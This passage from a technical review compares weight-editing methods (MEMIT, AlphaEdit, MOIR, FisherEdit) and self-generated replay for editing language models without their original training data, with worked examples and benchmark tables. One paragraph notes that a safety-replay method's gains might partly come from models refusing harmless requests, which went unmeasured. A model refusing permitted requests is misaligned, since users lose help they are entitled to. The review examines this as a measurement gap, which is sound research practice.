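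To change such a fact, the developer first finds the layers that supply it, usually by causal tracing. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject's words so that the model no longer gives the answer, then restores the original internal state one layer at a time and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. A short optimization then finds a new value $v^*$ that makes the model give the new answer. The edit must change the layer's output for the key $k$ by the residual, $v^*-Wk$.

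Many different weight changes $\Delta W$ would do this. To choose among them, the developer runs sample text through the model, collects the keys $k_1,\dots,k_N$ at the layer, and averages their products into the preservation covariance:

$$C=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}k_ik_i^\top.$$

A large entry on the diagonal of $C$ means that the sample text uses that component of the key heavily, and the other entries record which components are active together. The average squared disturbance that an edit causes on the sample text is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\Delta W\,C\,\Delta W^\top$. The change that minimizes this disturbance and still carries out the edit exactly is

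$$\Delta W=R\,(K^\top C^{-1}K)^{-1}K^\top C^{-1},$$

where $K$ has one column for each key to be edited and $R$ has one column for each residual. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ moves the change into directions that the sample text rarely uses. The inverse in brackets rescales it so that each edited key gets exactly the change it needs.

Suppose keys have only two components and the layer's output is a single number. The edited key is (1, 1) and its residual is 1. The edit should not change the layer's output for two other inputs, a history question with the key (10, 0) and a math problem with the key (0, 10).

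| Covariance $C$ | Weight change | Shift for history | Shift for math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (both components count equally) | (0.50, 0.50) | 5 | 5 |
| Diagonal entries 100 and 1 | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.1 | 9.9 |

The covariance in the bottom row could come from text with a lot of history and almost no math. It protects the history question almost perfectly but nearly doubles the damage to the math problem, because the two entries of the weight change must add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other. A real layer has thousands of components, which gives the edit many more ways to distribute the change, but using a covariance that misses a domain can still damage that domain more than using no covariance.

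*Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves that the constrained update depends on the sample text only through $C$. Giving more weight to errors in the layer's output that later layers are sensitive to doesn't change the update. The weighting cancels out of the solution because the edit already fixes the output for the edited keys. The developer can therefore control what the edit preserves only through the choice of sample text.

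### MEMIT's penalty and AlphaEdit's projection

MEMIT, which dates from 2022, can change thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. It doesn't insist on carrying out each edit exactly. It adds the error on the edited keys to $\lambda$ times the disturbance on the sample text, and minimizes the sum:

$$\Delta W=RK^\top\left(K_pK_p^\top+KK^\top+\lambda C\right)^{-1}.$$

Here $K_p$ contains the keys of earlier edits, which the new edit should also leave alone. In the two-component example, with diagonal entries 100 and 1, no earlier edits and $\lambda=1$, the weight change is about (0.005, 0.498). The math problem shifts by only 5, but the edited key gets only half the change it needs. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the result approaches the constrained update.

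Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replace the penalty with a hard limit. They split the covariance into its eigenvectors, which are directions at right angles to each other. The eigenvalue of each direction measures how strongly the sample text uses it. They discard every direction with an eigenvalue above 0.01 and build a matrix $P$ that projects onto the rest, called the null space. The update is

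$$\Delta W=RK^\top P\left(K_pK_p^\top P+KK^\top P+I\right)^{-1}.$$

If the sample text didn't use the remaining directions at all, this update would leave the layer's output for that text unchanged. In the example, a cutoff between 1 and 100 would block the first component completely. Without the identity matrix $I$, which keeps the update small, the weight change would be (0, 1). The output would shift by 10 for the math problem and wouldn't shift for the history question.

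Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on CounterFact, a benchmark that replaces true facts with false ones so that the new answers can't already be stored in the model. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT. For neighboring facts that should have stayed the same, the right answer was more probable than the false one in 67.9% of cases with AlphaEdit, compared with 51.6% with MEMIT and 89.5% before editing. The advantage depends on the model, since MEMIT made the new answer more probable in 98.6% of cases on GPT-J, an older model.

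### The collapse of math and code

MEMIT and AlphaEdit normally take their keys from 100,000 Wikipedia samples, and researchers usually check for damage by asking the model about facts similar to the edited ones. Kwon and colleagues point out that this check can't detect the loss of abilities unrelated to facts. They cite 2024 studies in which a single edit to less than 1% of an early Llama model's weights reduced its accuracy on unrelated tasks to nearly zero, and a series of MEMIT edits did the same to mathematical problem-solving. In a 2025 study of coding models, editing reduced the share of syntactically valid code by up to 86 percentage points.

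To test whether Wikipedia was to blame, Kwon and colleagues used OLMo 2, a model whose developers publish its training data. They could therefore do what the medical developer can't, and calculate the covariance from the real pretraining mixture. That mixture is about 95% web pages, 2% code, 2% scientific papers, 0.6% math and 0.1% Wikipedia. They made 2,000 CounterFact edits in one batch with MEMIT and changed only the source of the covariance. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems, and all scores are percentages:

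| Source of the covariance | MMLU | GSM8K (math) | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 59.2 | 77.3 | 39.0 |
| Usual Wikipedia sample | 52.7 | 35.2 | 14.0 |
| Wikipedia text from another collection | 55.0 | 37.8 | 23.2 |
| Real pretraining mixture | 55.2 | 48.5 | 23.8 |
| Text generated by the model | 54.8 | 48.3 | 26.8 |

With the usual Wikipedia sample, the model lost more than half of its math score and nearly two thirds of its programming score, but only about a ninth of its MMLU score. Using the real pretraining mixture instead prevented a good part of the math loss.

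The programming scores are harder to explain. Kwon and colleagues attribute the damage to the narrowness of encyclopedic text, but the edited model solved 15 more programming problems when the Wikipedia text came from a different collection. It solved only one more than that with the real mixture, which contains code. Some of the difference must therefore come from something other than coverage of code, perhaps from how each collection cleans and formats its pages.

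Better coverage also made the edits slightly less accurate. The model predicted 83% of the tokens in the new answers correctly with the Wikipedia covariance, 79% with the real mixture and 77% with generated text. Better coverage only postponed the collapse, and after 5,000 edits, GSM8K scores were 0.9%, 5.1% and 3.0% respectively.

### Letting the model supply the text

The bottom row of the table comes from MOIR, the method that Kwon and colleagues propose for models whose training data is unavailable. MOIR picks one token at random from the model's vocabulary, lets the model continue for up to 256 tokens, and repeats this 100,000 times without filtering the results. It then runs the text through the model and calculates the covariance in the usual way. MOIR uses this text only to measure which directions the model uses, not to train it.

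Generated text did about as well as the real pretraining mixture, though one might expect it to be a poor copy. Kwon and colleagues suggest that post-training changes how the model uses its layers, so the pretraining mixture no longer represents the finished model. They support this by measuring the probability the model assigns to different kinds of text. By this measure, MOIR's output was closest to the post-training data, while Wikipedia was three to four times further away. But this comparison reduces each document to a single number, so two collections about entirely different subjects could match.

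The random token matters because chat models tend to start their text in the same few ways. When Kwon and colleagues gave OLMo 2 only the token that marks the start of a text, more than half of the samples opened with the marker for an assistant's turn. Many continued with "Certainly!", the solution to an imagined math problem, or a refusal. With a random first token, no opening accounted for more than 0.66% of the samples, and the text included database queries, C++ code, French prose, quiz questions and a mathematical proof.

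Opening the model's text with one random token gave a combined score of 0.607 on six tests of general ability, averaged over runs of 1,000 to 5,000 edits, compared with 0.544 for the start token. Longer random openings scored lower than one token, falling to 0.565 with four. Kwon and colleagues explain that a model can recover from one odd token and write normally, whereas four random tokens usually form nonsense that influences everything after it. Most of the single random token's advantage over the start token appeared in long runs, and after 1,000 edits the start token was slightly ahead.

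MOIR's covariance helped most with AlphaEdit on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which scored 88.2% on GSM8K before editing. After 20,000 edits in one batch, the model scored 79.9% with MOIR's covariance and 10.9% with Wikipedia's. The gap was much smaller on MMLU, with scores of 67.7% and 53.5%.

With MOIR's covariance, the GSM8K score rose as the batch grew, from 74.6% at 5,000 edits to 79.9% at 20,000. More editing shouldn't repair a model, so the score probably rose because larger batches made a smaller share of their intended changes. Between 5,000 and 10,000 edits, the share of new-answer tokens that the model predicted correctly fell from 72.8% to 47.4% with MOIR, and from 80.9% to 62.0% with Wikipedia. Weaker edits may therefore explain some of MOIR's advantage on Qwen3-8B, but the gap on GSM8K is too large for them to explain all of it.

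The benefit also depends on the model and the editing method. With AlphaEdit on Llama 3.1 8B, the GSM8K score after 20,000 edits was about 72% with either covariance, and OLMo 2 also showed almost no difference. With MEMIT, MOIR helped all three models. After 2,000 edits, it kept Llama's GSM8K score at 37.5%, compared with 4.0% with the Wikipedia covariance.

MOIR can also protect distant abilities at the expense of nearby ones. When Kwon and colleagues made 5,000 sequential edits to Qwen3-8B with AlphaEdit, MOIR's covariance kept the GSM8K score at 56.5%, compared with 0.2% for Wikipedia's. But the model answered only 36.9% of the neighboring facts correctly, compared with 57.3% with Wikipedia's covariance. Accuracy on neighboring facts was also lower with MOIR's covariance for Llama and OLMo, by 10 and 15 points. This is expected from the two-component example, because text that contains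 more code and math gives less weight to encyclopedic facts, so the edit disturbs those facts more.

The medical developer needs both kinds of protection. Covariances from different sources can be added with chosen weights, as Kwon and colleagues did for the real pretraining mixture. The developer could combine the covariances of model-generated text and public medical text this way, although the experiments don't include that combination.

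Generating the text takes about two hours per model, and calculating the covariance takes about 15 minutes on one A100, a data-center graphics card. For Qwen3-8B, the matrix for each edited layer has about 151 million entries, and the developer can reuse it for every later edit. The method depends on the model producing varied text. Kwon and colleagues warn that a model whose post-training has made its output very uniform may seldom generate text that uses the rare abilities that most need protection. They also tested only chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

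### The null space is only approximate

AlphaEdit's guarantee applies to directions that the sample text doesn't use at all. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that a real covariance matrix usually has no such directions, because all its eigenvalues are positive. AlphaEdit treats the small ones as zero, so each edit slightly changes the model's output on the sample text, and these changes can add up.

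*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, which uses the same kind of projection for unlearning, gives a limit on this disturbance. Let $H$ be the matrix of protected activations and $\gamma$ the cutoff applied to the eigenvalues of $HH^\top$. Then

$$\lVert\Delta W\,H\rVert\le\sqrt{\gamma}\,\lVert\Delta W\rVert.$$

With a cutoff of 0.01, the total disturbance can reach a tenth of the size of the weight change. A low cutoff therefore protects the model only while the weight change stays small.

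Liu and colleagues measured this disturbance, which they call knowledge leakage, while making 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B one at a time. AlphaEdit's leakage grew steadily and was often higher than MEMIT's, although it was supposed to be zero. After 5,000 CounterFact edits, AlphaEdit's success rate was 95.9% on GPT-J but zero on Llama 3 8B and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, because those two models no longer worked.

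Their method, BetaEdit, puts MEMIT's penalty back into AlphaEdit's formula so the edit avoids even weakly used directions where it can. It also adds the keys of earlier edits to the covariance and recalculates the projection every 1,000 edits. After 10,000 edits, its success rate was still 73% on Llama and 79% on Qwen. When Liu and colleagues removed either change, both models collapsed within 5,000 CounterFact edits.

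In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) question whether AlphaEdit's projection has much effect. In a layer of Llama 3 8B with more than 14,000 directions, only a few dozen had eigenvalues above the cutoff. The projection therefore left almost every direction open, and turning it off made little difference to the results. The results depended instead on the identity matrix in AlphaEdit's formula, which penalizes the size of the weight change. When they made this penalty very weak, the edits became unstable and performance collapsed. Lowering the cutoff so that the projection blocked more directions protected neighboring facts better but made the edits less successful.

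If the projection blocks almost nothing, it makes little difference which text it comes from. This may be why the source of the covariance hardly mattered when Kwon and colleagues used AlphaEdit on Llama and OLMo. It doesn't explain the large effect on Qwen3-8B, but they tuned the cutoff separately for each model and may have chosen a stricter one for Qwen3-8B. The same objection doesn't apply to their MEMIT results, because MEMIT uses the whole covariance and not only the directions above a cutoff.

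FisherEdit replaces the projection with a penalty on weight changes that is larger for more important weights, much like elastic weight consolidation. It estimates each weight's importance from 1,000 MMLU questions, so it needs no original training data. Yang and colleagues averaged the scores for success on the edited facts, success on paraphrases of them, and preservation of neighboring facts. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, FisherEdit averaged 88.8 and AlphaEdit 87.7. A version that penalized changes to all weights equally also averaged 87.7, matching AlphaEdit's null-space projection.

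FisherEdit's advantage on these scores is small, but it also kept programming scores more stable and took 18 minutes to prepare, compared with almost 11 hours for AlphaEdit. Yang and colleagues stopped at 1,000 edits, before the point where AlphaEdit collapsed in other tests.

An independent replication of AlphaEdit found similar limits. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed the method's success rates after 2,000 edits on the three models used in the original paper, but performance on Llama 3 8B fell sharply after about 5,000 edits. By 10,000, the model's MMLU score had dropped from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score on XSTest, which in this version measures whether a model refuses unsafe prompts and answers harmless ones that look unsafe, also declined after 5,000 edits. Correcting thousands of facts can therefore affect a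 model's safety training, even if none of those facts concern safety.

AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models even at 2,000 edits, with success rates of 49% on Phi-3 and 45% on Gemma 2, where chance is 50%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that these models' layers don't match the assumptions in AlphaEdit's formula. Gemma 2, for example, rescales the output of the feed-forward network before adding it to the internal state, so a calculated change doesn't have its intended size when it is added.

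Some of these results remain unexplained. GPT-J's success rate dropped to 48% after 5,000 edits and was back at 98% after 10,000. Edited models also produced incoherent text while scoring well on edited facts. The success scores couldn't have detected this because they compare only the probabilities of two given answers. The published code also has a fault in its text generation, so the edits may not have caused all of the incoherence.

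### From facts to behaviors

Almost all of this evidence comes from edits to single facts. Such an edit has a definite subject, a key that the method can read at the subject's last word, and a short new answer. Dangerous medical advice has none of these, since the medical developer's prompts describe symptoms in many ways and the answers run to several sentences.

Liu and colleagues found that edits succeeded less often when they took the key from the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is", instead of from the subject. On the same factual benchmark, after 300 edits to Llama 3 8B, the success rate was 54.7% with the last token and 96.8% with the subject. After 2,000 edits, it was zero with the last token and 95.6% with the subject.

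Similar keys with different targets need very large weight changes. In the two-component example, suppose a second edited key, (1, 1.1), needs a residual of −1. The only weight change that satisfies both edits is (21, −20), which shifts the output for the history question by 210 instead of 5. A developer who treated each of the 500 bad answers as a separate fact could easily run into this problem, because two patients may describe their chest pain in nearly the same words and need different advice.

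The covariance is easier to reuse than the rest of the method because it describes the text to preserve and doesn't depend on what the edit is for. A developer can therefore use it to restrict other kinds of weight change. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* tests this on unlearning. Its method, UUE, inserts an extra matrix after the feed-forward networks of several middle blocks. The matrix starts as the identity, so it initially changes nothing. For each token in the forget set, UUE finds a small adjustment to the internal activations that would make the unwanted answer more likely. It then changes the matrix to move the activations towards the opposite of the adjusted ones, and restricts this change to directions that a retain set barely uses.

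One test used WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The forget set contained documents on biological and computer security, and the retain set was WikiText, a public collection of Wikipedia articles. The medical developer could therefore have run the same procedure. The table shows the results for Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, as percentages. RMU is an older unlearning method that pushes activations towards random vectors. Guessing gives 25%:

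| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.5 | 44.5 | 60.8 |
| NPO | 48.2 | 34.1 | 44.0 |
| RMU | 40.9 | 30.4 | 42.4 |
| UUE | 37.0 | 33.8 | 48.7 |

UUE was a better compromise than either alternative, but it still lowered the MMLU score by 12 points and left some of the hazardous knowledge in place. The MMLU evaluation focused on subjects close to biology and computer security, so much of the loss may have been in knowledge near the target, which general Wikipedia articles do little to protect. The larger Yi-34B lost much less, with its MMLU score falling from 72.6% to 71.0%. Its score on hazardous biology fell from 75.3% to 45.2% but remained further above chance than Zephyr's.

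The projection appears to matter more here than it did in Yang and colleagues' tests of AlphaEdit. On TOFU, removing the projection clearly reduced both general ability and performance on the retained authors. Those results depended partly on examples from the retained authors, which a developer without the original data wouldn't have. Using less WikiText had little effect until the sample became very small, when general ability declined. Several of the edited model's answers about forgotten authors were incomplete or incoherent, such as "I can't reliably the birthplace" in response to a question about where one author was born.

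UUE's retain set came from existing text, and Kwon and colleagues tested MOIR only on facts, so neither experiment shows how well a covariance from generated text would work for removing a behavior. Protecting a direction also prevents the edit from using it, so if the forget set's activations lay entirely within the protected directions, no permitted edit could affect them. This is a problem for the medical developer because good and bad advice about the same drug share most of their features. The more medical text the developer includes in the covariance, the more the projection also protects the dangerous advice.

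## Replacing the missing data with the model's own text

A language model writes text that resembles its training data, so a developer without the original data can use the model to generate a substitute. Synthetic replay mixes the generated text into the training data for the edit, whereas MOIR only measured the model's activations on such text.

### Why training on samples preserves the model

The ideal objective needs $Q$, the distribution of inputs that the edit should leave alone. Bansal and Sanghavi use the text that the original model generates in its place, and penalize the forward KL over whole strings. This KL splits into two parts:

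$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta^*}\,\|\,p_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\theta^*}}\left[\log p_{\theta^*}(x)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\theta^*}}\left[-\log p_\theta(x)\right].$$

The first part depends only on the frozen original model, so training can't change it. The second part is the ordinary pretraining loss, measured on text sampled from the original model. Lowering this loss lowers the forward KL by the same amount.

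In the first chest-pain example, the original model gave the two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the edited model gave each 0.5. On answers sampled from the original, the edited model's average loss is 0.69. If it matched the original exactly, the loss would be 0.33. The difference, about 0.37, is the forward KL.

The same equation explains why real training data isn't an exact replacement. The loss on real text is lowest when the model matches that text, and the original model never matched it perfectly. Training on real text can therefore move the model away from the original, even if the text comes from the original training data.

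Generated text doesn't recover $Q$, however. The KL over whole strings is the sum of the next-token KLs after every possible prefix, each weighted by the probability that the original model generates that prefix. Replay therefore protects the model's behavior in a given context in proportion to how often the model generates that context unprompted. If users often ask about drug interactions but the model rarely writes such questions itself, the replay data will contain few examples that protect its answers.

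### Sampled tokens and full probabilities

The developer can also run the frozen original model on the generated text and train the edited model to match its probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. This has the same average gradient as next-token training on that text, but gives a less noisy estimate of it.

At a given position, next-token training changes the logit of a token $v$ using the gradient $p_\theta(v)-1$ if $v$ is the sampled token, and $p_\theta(v)$ if it isn't. Since the original model samples $v$ with probability $p_{\theta^*}(v)$, the average gradient is

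$$p_\theta(v)-p_{\theta^*}(v),$$

which is exactly the gradient of the KL between the two models' full distributions at that position.

At the start of an edit, the two models are identical and this difference is zero, so comparing full probabilities doesn't change the weights. Next-token training still can, because its gradient depends on which token was sampled. If the original gives "ambulance" a probability of 0.9, the gradient for that token's logit is −0.1 in nine samples out of ten and +0.9 in the tenth. These cancel on average, but a small batch may contain too many of one or the other and change the weights needlessly.

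In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) prove that a KL estimate that uses full next-token probabilities never varies more than one that uses only the sampled tokens. They estimated the KL between two versions of GPT-2, a small model, before and after fine-tuning it to write positive film reviews. Both methods gave an average of 6.76, with a standard deviation of 0.11 for full probabilities and 0.16 for sampled tokens, so the sampled-token method would need about twice as many samples to be equally precise. They prove a similar result for gradients, but only for the reverse KL.

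Training on the original model's full probabilities takes more compute because the frozen original also has to process all the replay text, which usually means keeping a second model in memory. With next-token training, the developer can generate the text once and then no longer needs the original.

### The procedure

The basic method has four steps:

1. Freeze a copy of the original model.
2. Give it only the token that marks the start of a text, let it write until the text ends or reaches a set length, and repeat.
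3. Mix the generated texts with the training data for the edit.
4. Train the model on both, counting the loss on every token of the generated texts.

With $L_{\text{edit}}$ for the loss that drives the edit, the objective is

$$L_{\text{edit}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\theta^*}}\left[-\log p_\theta(x)\right].$$

Bansal and Sanghavi call the second step context-free generation, because the model receives no question or instruction. In principle, the sampling should use the model's probabilities unchanged, but they used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95, a common setting that keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% and discards the rest. Changing the temperature, which controls how varied the samples are, between 0.6 and 1.2 changed the average score on earlier abilities by only about half a point.

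Kwon and colleagues needed a random token to get varied text from OLMo 2. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the start token, and its first three texts still differed. One began with the title of a clinical trial, another with a history of Cinderella and the third with Python code. A developer should read a few hundred samples of a model's text before relying on it.

### Learning math without losing the rest

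Bansal and Sanghavi tested the method on OLMo-1B, a small model with no chat training and almost no ability in math. They fine-tuned it on about 400,000 math examples and measured the result with GSM8K. To track earlier abilities, they averaged its scores on commonsense questions, MMLU, exam questions and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. OLMo's pretraining data is public, so they could also compare generated text with the real thing. All scores are percentages:

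| Model | Earlier abilities | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.50 | 1.59 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.55 | 29.49 |
| With context-free text | 28.24 | 29.34 |
| With real pretraining data | 24.73 | 15.09 |
| With the original's answers to the math prompts | 25.05 | 19.71 |
| LoRA | 28.18 | 20.17 |
| Squared-distance penalty | 27.28 | 28.43 |
| Halfway average | 26.78 | 14.56 |

Context-free text prevented about four fifths of the loss and barely reduced the gain in math. LoRA preserved earlier abilities equally well, but the model learned much less. The squared-distance penalty came closest overall to matching context-free text, doing about one point worse on each measure.

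The rows that show a large advantage over real pretraining data use different amounts of text. The result for context-free text is the best from several amounts, with one generated text for every two math examples, while the result for real data uses one text per example. With equal amounts, context-free text still did clearly better than real data, scoring 27.38 on earlier abilities and 26.00 on GSM8K. But nearly all of the advantage in earlier abilities comes from BIG-Bench Hard, where the model scored 23.2% with context-free text and 10.7% with real data. On commonsense questions the two were almost level, at 47.0% and 46.7%. MMLU scores were not useful for comparing the methods, because even the original model scored no better than guessing.

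Bansal and Sanghavi suggest that real pretraining data is too noisy to work well. The original model's answers to the math prompts failed for a more obvious reason. Nearly all of them were wrong, so the model trained on a right answer and a wrong answer to the same question. (The next section covers comparisons with the original model on the edit's own prompts.)

A developer may not need much generated text. With one generated text for every ten math examples, the model scored 27.59 on earlier abilities and 28.43 on GSM8K. With two generated texts per math example, its GSM8K score fell to 22.52 and its score on earlier abilities did not improve.

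### Keeping a reasoning model's habits

The second experiment is closer to the medical developer's situation. Bansal and Sanghavi fine-tuned R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, on 32,000 worked medical questions. They tested it on three sets of medical exam questions and on math, programming and science problems. They also counted how often it wrote "Wait" in each answer to a medical question, as a rough measure of how often it stopped to correct itself:

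| Model | Medical average | AIME24 (math) | MATH500 | GPQA (science) | "Wait" per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.6 | 45.0 | 84.0 | 49.0 | 4.89 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 48.1 | 35.8 | 81.8 | 43.4 | 2.37 |
| LoRA | 47.0 | 34.2 | 82.0 | 39.4 | 3.11 |
| Halfway average | 51.9 | 40.0 | 83.2 | 43.9 | 3.75 |
| With context-free text | 52.5 | 51.7 | 84.6 | 44.4 | 4.22 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model corrected itself half as often and its answers were about 40% shorter. Its medical scores still rose, so a developer who tested only medicine would have missed the loss. With context-free text, the model kept most of its self-correction, and its medical scores rose even more. Bansal and Sanghavi argue that medical questions also require self-correction, so a model that still corrects itself makes better use of what it has learned.

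The model's context-free texts often contained "Wait" even without a question to answer, which may be why they preserved the habit. With these texts, the model recovered only one of the 5.6 points it had lost in science. Its math score was higher than the original's, but probably by chance, because AIME24 is so small.

### Substitute text

When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned their 205-million-weight model on mathematical text, penalizing the KL on generated text prevented forgetting as well as penalizing it on real pretraining data. Next-token training on either kind of text was only slightly less effective.

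The choice of loss mattered much more when the replay text didn't come from the model itself. Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and tracked its average score on three tests of science and general knowledge. Since Llama's pretraining data isn't public, they substituted the training data for OLMo 3, another developer's model. When the loss compared the fine-tuned model's full next-token probabilities with the original model's, the substitute and Llama's own text both prevented almost all the forgetting. Ordinary next-token training on the substitute caused more forgetting than using no replay.

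When the text comes from another source, such as OLMo's data, next-token training teaches the model a new distribution, because it rewards the model for predicting that text better. Comparing the edited model's full probabilities with the original's penalizes only changes in the model's predictions, whoever wrote the text. A developer with enough memory for both models can therefore use almost any varied text, including public medical text. A developer using next-token training should stick to text generated by the model itself.

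Replay also makes faster training safer. When Marek and colleagues trained small models on English and then on Spanish, replay let them use a high learning rate without the usual damage.

### Models near capacity

Replay can't prevent forgetting if the model has no room for anything new. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model stores about 2 to 4 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 6 million weights holds at most 3 megabytes.

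They trained such a model on 100 billion tokens of text, or about 17,000 tokens per weight, and then fine-tuned it on Spanish with a KL penalty on generated text. It could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and changing the strength of the penalty only shifted the balance between the two. A model trained on 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish with no loss of English. Among models that were equally good at English, larger ones forgot less, although replay made a bigger difference than size.

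Marek and colleagues note that developers have trained some small models for everyday use on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, so this limit could affect real products. The limit is probably less of a problem for the medical developer, because removing a behavior should require less new information than learning a language. Most of these experiments used models with 46 million weights or fewer, and only the Verilog experiment used one with more than a billion.

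### Asking the model for questions and answers

Text that a chat model generates without a prompt may include few conversations, which are what its users care about. Several methods therefore prompt the model to write questions and then answer them.

Since 1995, researchers have had models rehearse earlier examples to prevent forgetting, and since 2017 they have used models to generate those examples. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential version for language models. The method prompts the base model with two examples of an earlier task to generate more like them. The most recently trained version of the model then rewrites the answers, and a clustering step selects a varied set.

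Huang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on five tasks in a row and measured how closely its answers to all five matched the correct ones. The average score was 19.0 without rehearsal, 50.3 with a tenth of the real examples, 52.2 with synthetic ones, and 53.1 when the model trained on all the tasks at once. In one of the three task orders, a squared-distance penalty scored 29.2 and elastic weight consolidation 15.9, compared with 52.6 for synthetic examples. Rehearsing the real questions with the model's own answers also scored higher than rehearsing the real examples, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the answers.

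Rehearsal protected abilities outside those tasks less completely. After the same training, the MMLU score of Alpaca-7B, an early chat model, fell from 41.0% to 34.1% without rehearsal and to 37.1% with it. The method also needs a few examples of each earlier task. New examples of the same task worked about as well as ones from the original data, but the developer still has to know which tasks to protect.

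Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) remove that requirement in *Talking to Yourself*. Their method, SA-SFT, gives the frozen model only the marker that opens a user's turn, or a general request for questions about everyday life, and the model writes a question and then answers it. They fine-tuned five chat models with 3 to 13 billion weights on 10,000 examples from five language tasks, plus 10,000 of these self-dialogues.

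They compared the models on five general benchmarks, with both full fine-tuning and LoRA, for a total of 50 comparisons. By their count, the self-dialogues reduced forgetting in all 50 and gave the best result of any method in 40. Performance did not always stay close to the original model's, although the abstract calls it comparable. Llama-2-7B's instruction-following score fell from 44.6% to 0.7% after ordinary full fine-tuning, and to 25.1% with self-dialogues.

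Text from other models protected much less. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with LoRA, replaying dialogues from six models in turn. Without replay, training lowered its GSM8K score from 75.8% to 65.6%. The score after training was 74.2% with Llama 3 8B's own dialogues and 72.8% with dialogues from the much larger Llama 3 70B. With dialogues from Qwen2.5-7B, which scores higher on GSM8K than Llama 3 8B, it was 62.4%, worse than with no replay. This fits the Verilog result, since SA-SFT uses next-token training.

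Mixing in real math data didn't help much either. With GSM8K's own training problems, Llama's math score dropped sharply at first and hadn't fully recovered by the end of training, whereas with self-dialogues it stayed almost level throughout.

The largest model in any of these experiments is Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, had it write 100,000 instructions and fine-tuned it on a mix of 83% general data and 17% medical questions. When the general data was the model's own unfiltered answers to those instructions, its average on four general tests fell from 39.00 to 38.81. When eight public datasets were each used as the general data instead, the averages ranged from 35.91 to 38.81, with the biggest losses in math.

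Generated data therefore matched the best public dataset, without the need to identify that dataset first. But Ding and Wang don't report results for a model trained only on the medical questions, so it is unclear how much that training alone would have made the model forget. They also don't report how well the models learned the medical material.

Developers already use the method. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built on Nemotron 3 Super, whose post-training data is public. The training mix included a sample of that data and text generated by the unmodified Nemotron, so the result can't show how well generated text alone would have worked.

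### Replaying safety data

Generated text can also protect a single trait that the developer knows is at risk. Refusing harmful requests is one example, since even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken it. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) prompt the model to write requests covering a list of safety topics and then answer them. They filter out duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant requests. A separate safety classifier then checks the answers, and the method replaces unsafe ones with safe ones.

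They fine-tuned four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights on five tasks, with safety data making up 10% of the training mix. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on four safety tests, averaged over the five tasks. AEGIS and BeaverTails are public safety datasets:

| Safety data | Llama 3 | OLMo 2 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 | 0.95 | 16.41 | 45.54 |
| AEGIS | 3.62 | 2.53 | 11.78 | 12.81 |
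| BeaverTails | 31.60 | 14.01 | 42.21 | 43.42 |
| Original safety data | – | 0.60 | – | – |
| GR-SAP | 0.58 | 0.50 | 10.70 | 13.68 |

GR-SAP reduced harmful answers in every model, while the public datasets were unreliable. One of them, BeaverTails, made Llama 3 five times as harmful as it was with no safety data. Of the four models, only OLMo 2 has public original safety data, and the generated data worked as well as the real data there. That comparison is weak evidence, though, because OLMo 2 gave harmful answers less than 1% of the time even without any safety data.

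Adding more replay data can make a model less safe. When Llama 3 was trained on math, raising the share of safety data from 10% to 30% increased its rate of harmful answers on one test from 0.86% to 8.07%. Fang and colleagues suggest that too much added data makes the model distinguish less clearly between safe and unsafe requests.

Most models learned the new tasks almost as well with the safety data, but Mistral's accuracy on medical exam questions was lower with it (52.7%) than without it (56.9%). Fang and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal either. Since the method trains models on refusals, some of the safety improvement could come from models refusing harmless requests, which the safety tests wouldn't detect.

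### Abilities that the samples miss

A finite sample can leave out rare abilities altogether. Suppose an ability appears in one of every 100,000 texts that the model generates. The chance that at least one of 10,000 texts contains it is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx 1-e^{-0.1}\approx 9.5\%.$$

Ding and Wang generated 100,000 instructions. With that many texts, the chance is 63%, and reaching 95% takes about 300,000 texts. Even then, a few examples among hundreds of thousands would have little influence on training.

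Common sampling settings make this worse. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95 never selects a token from the least likely 5% of the probability mass, so if an ability's output starts with such a token, it will never appear in the samples, however many are drawn. Sun and colleagues used a threshold of 0.9 and a temperature of 0.7, which exclude even more tokens.

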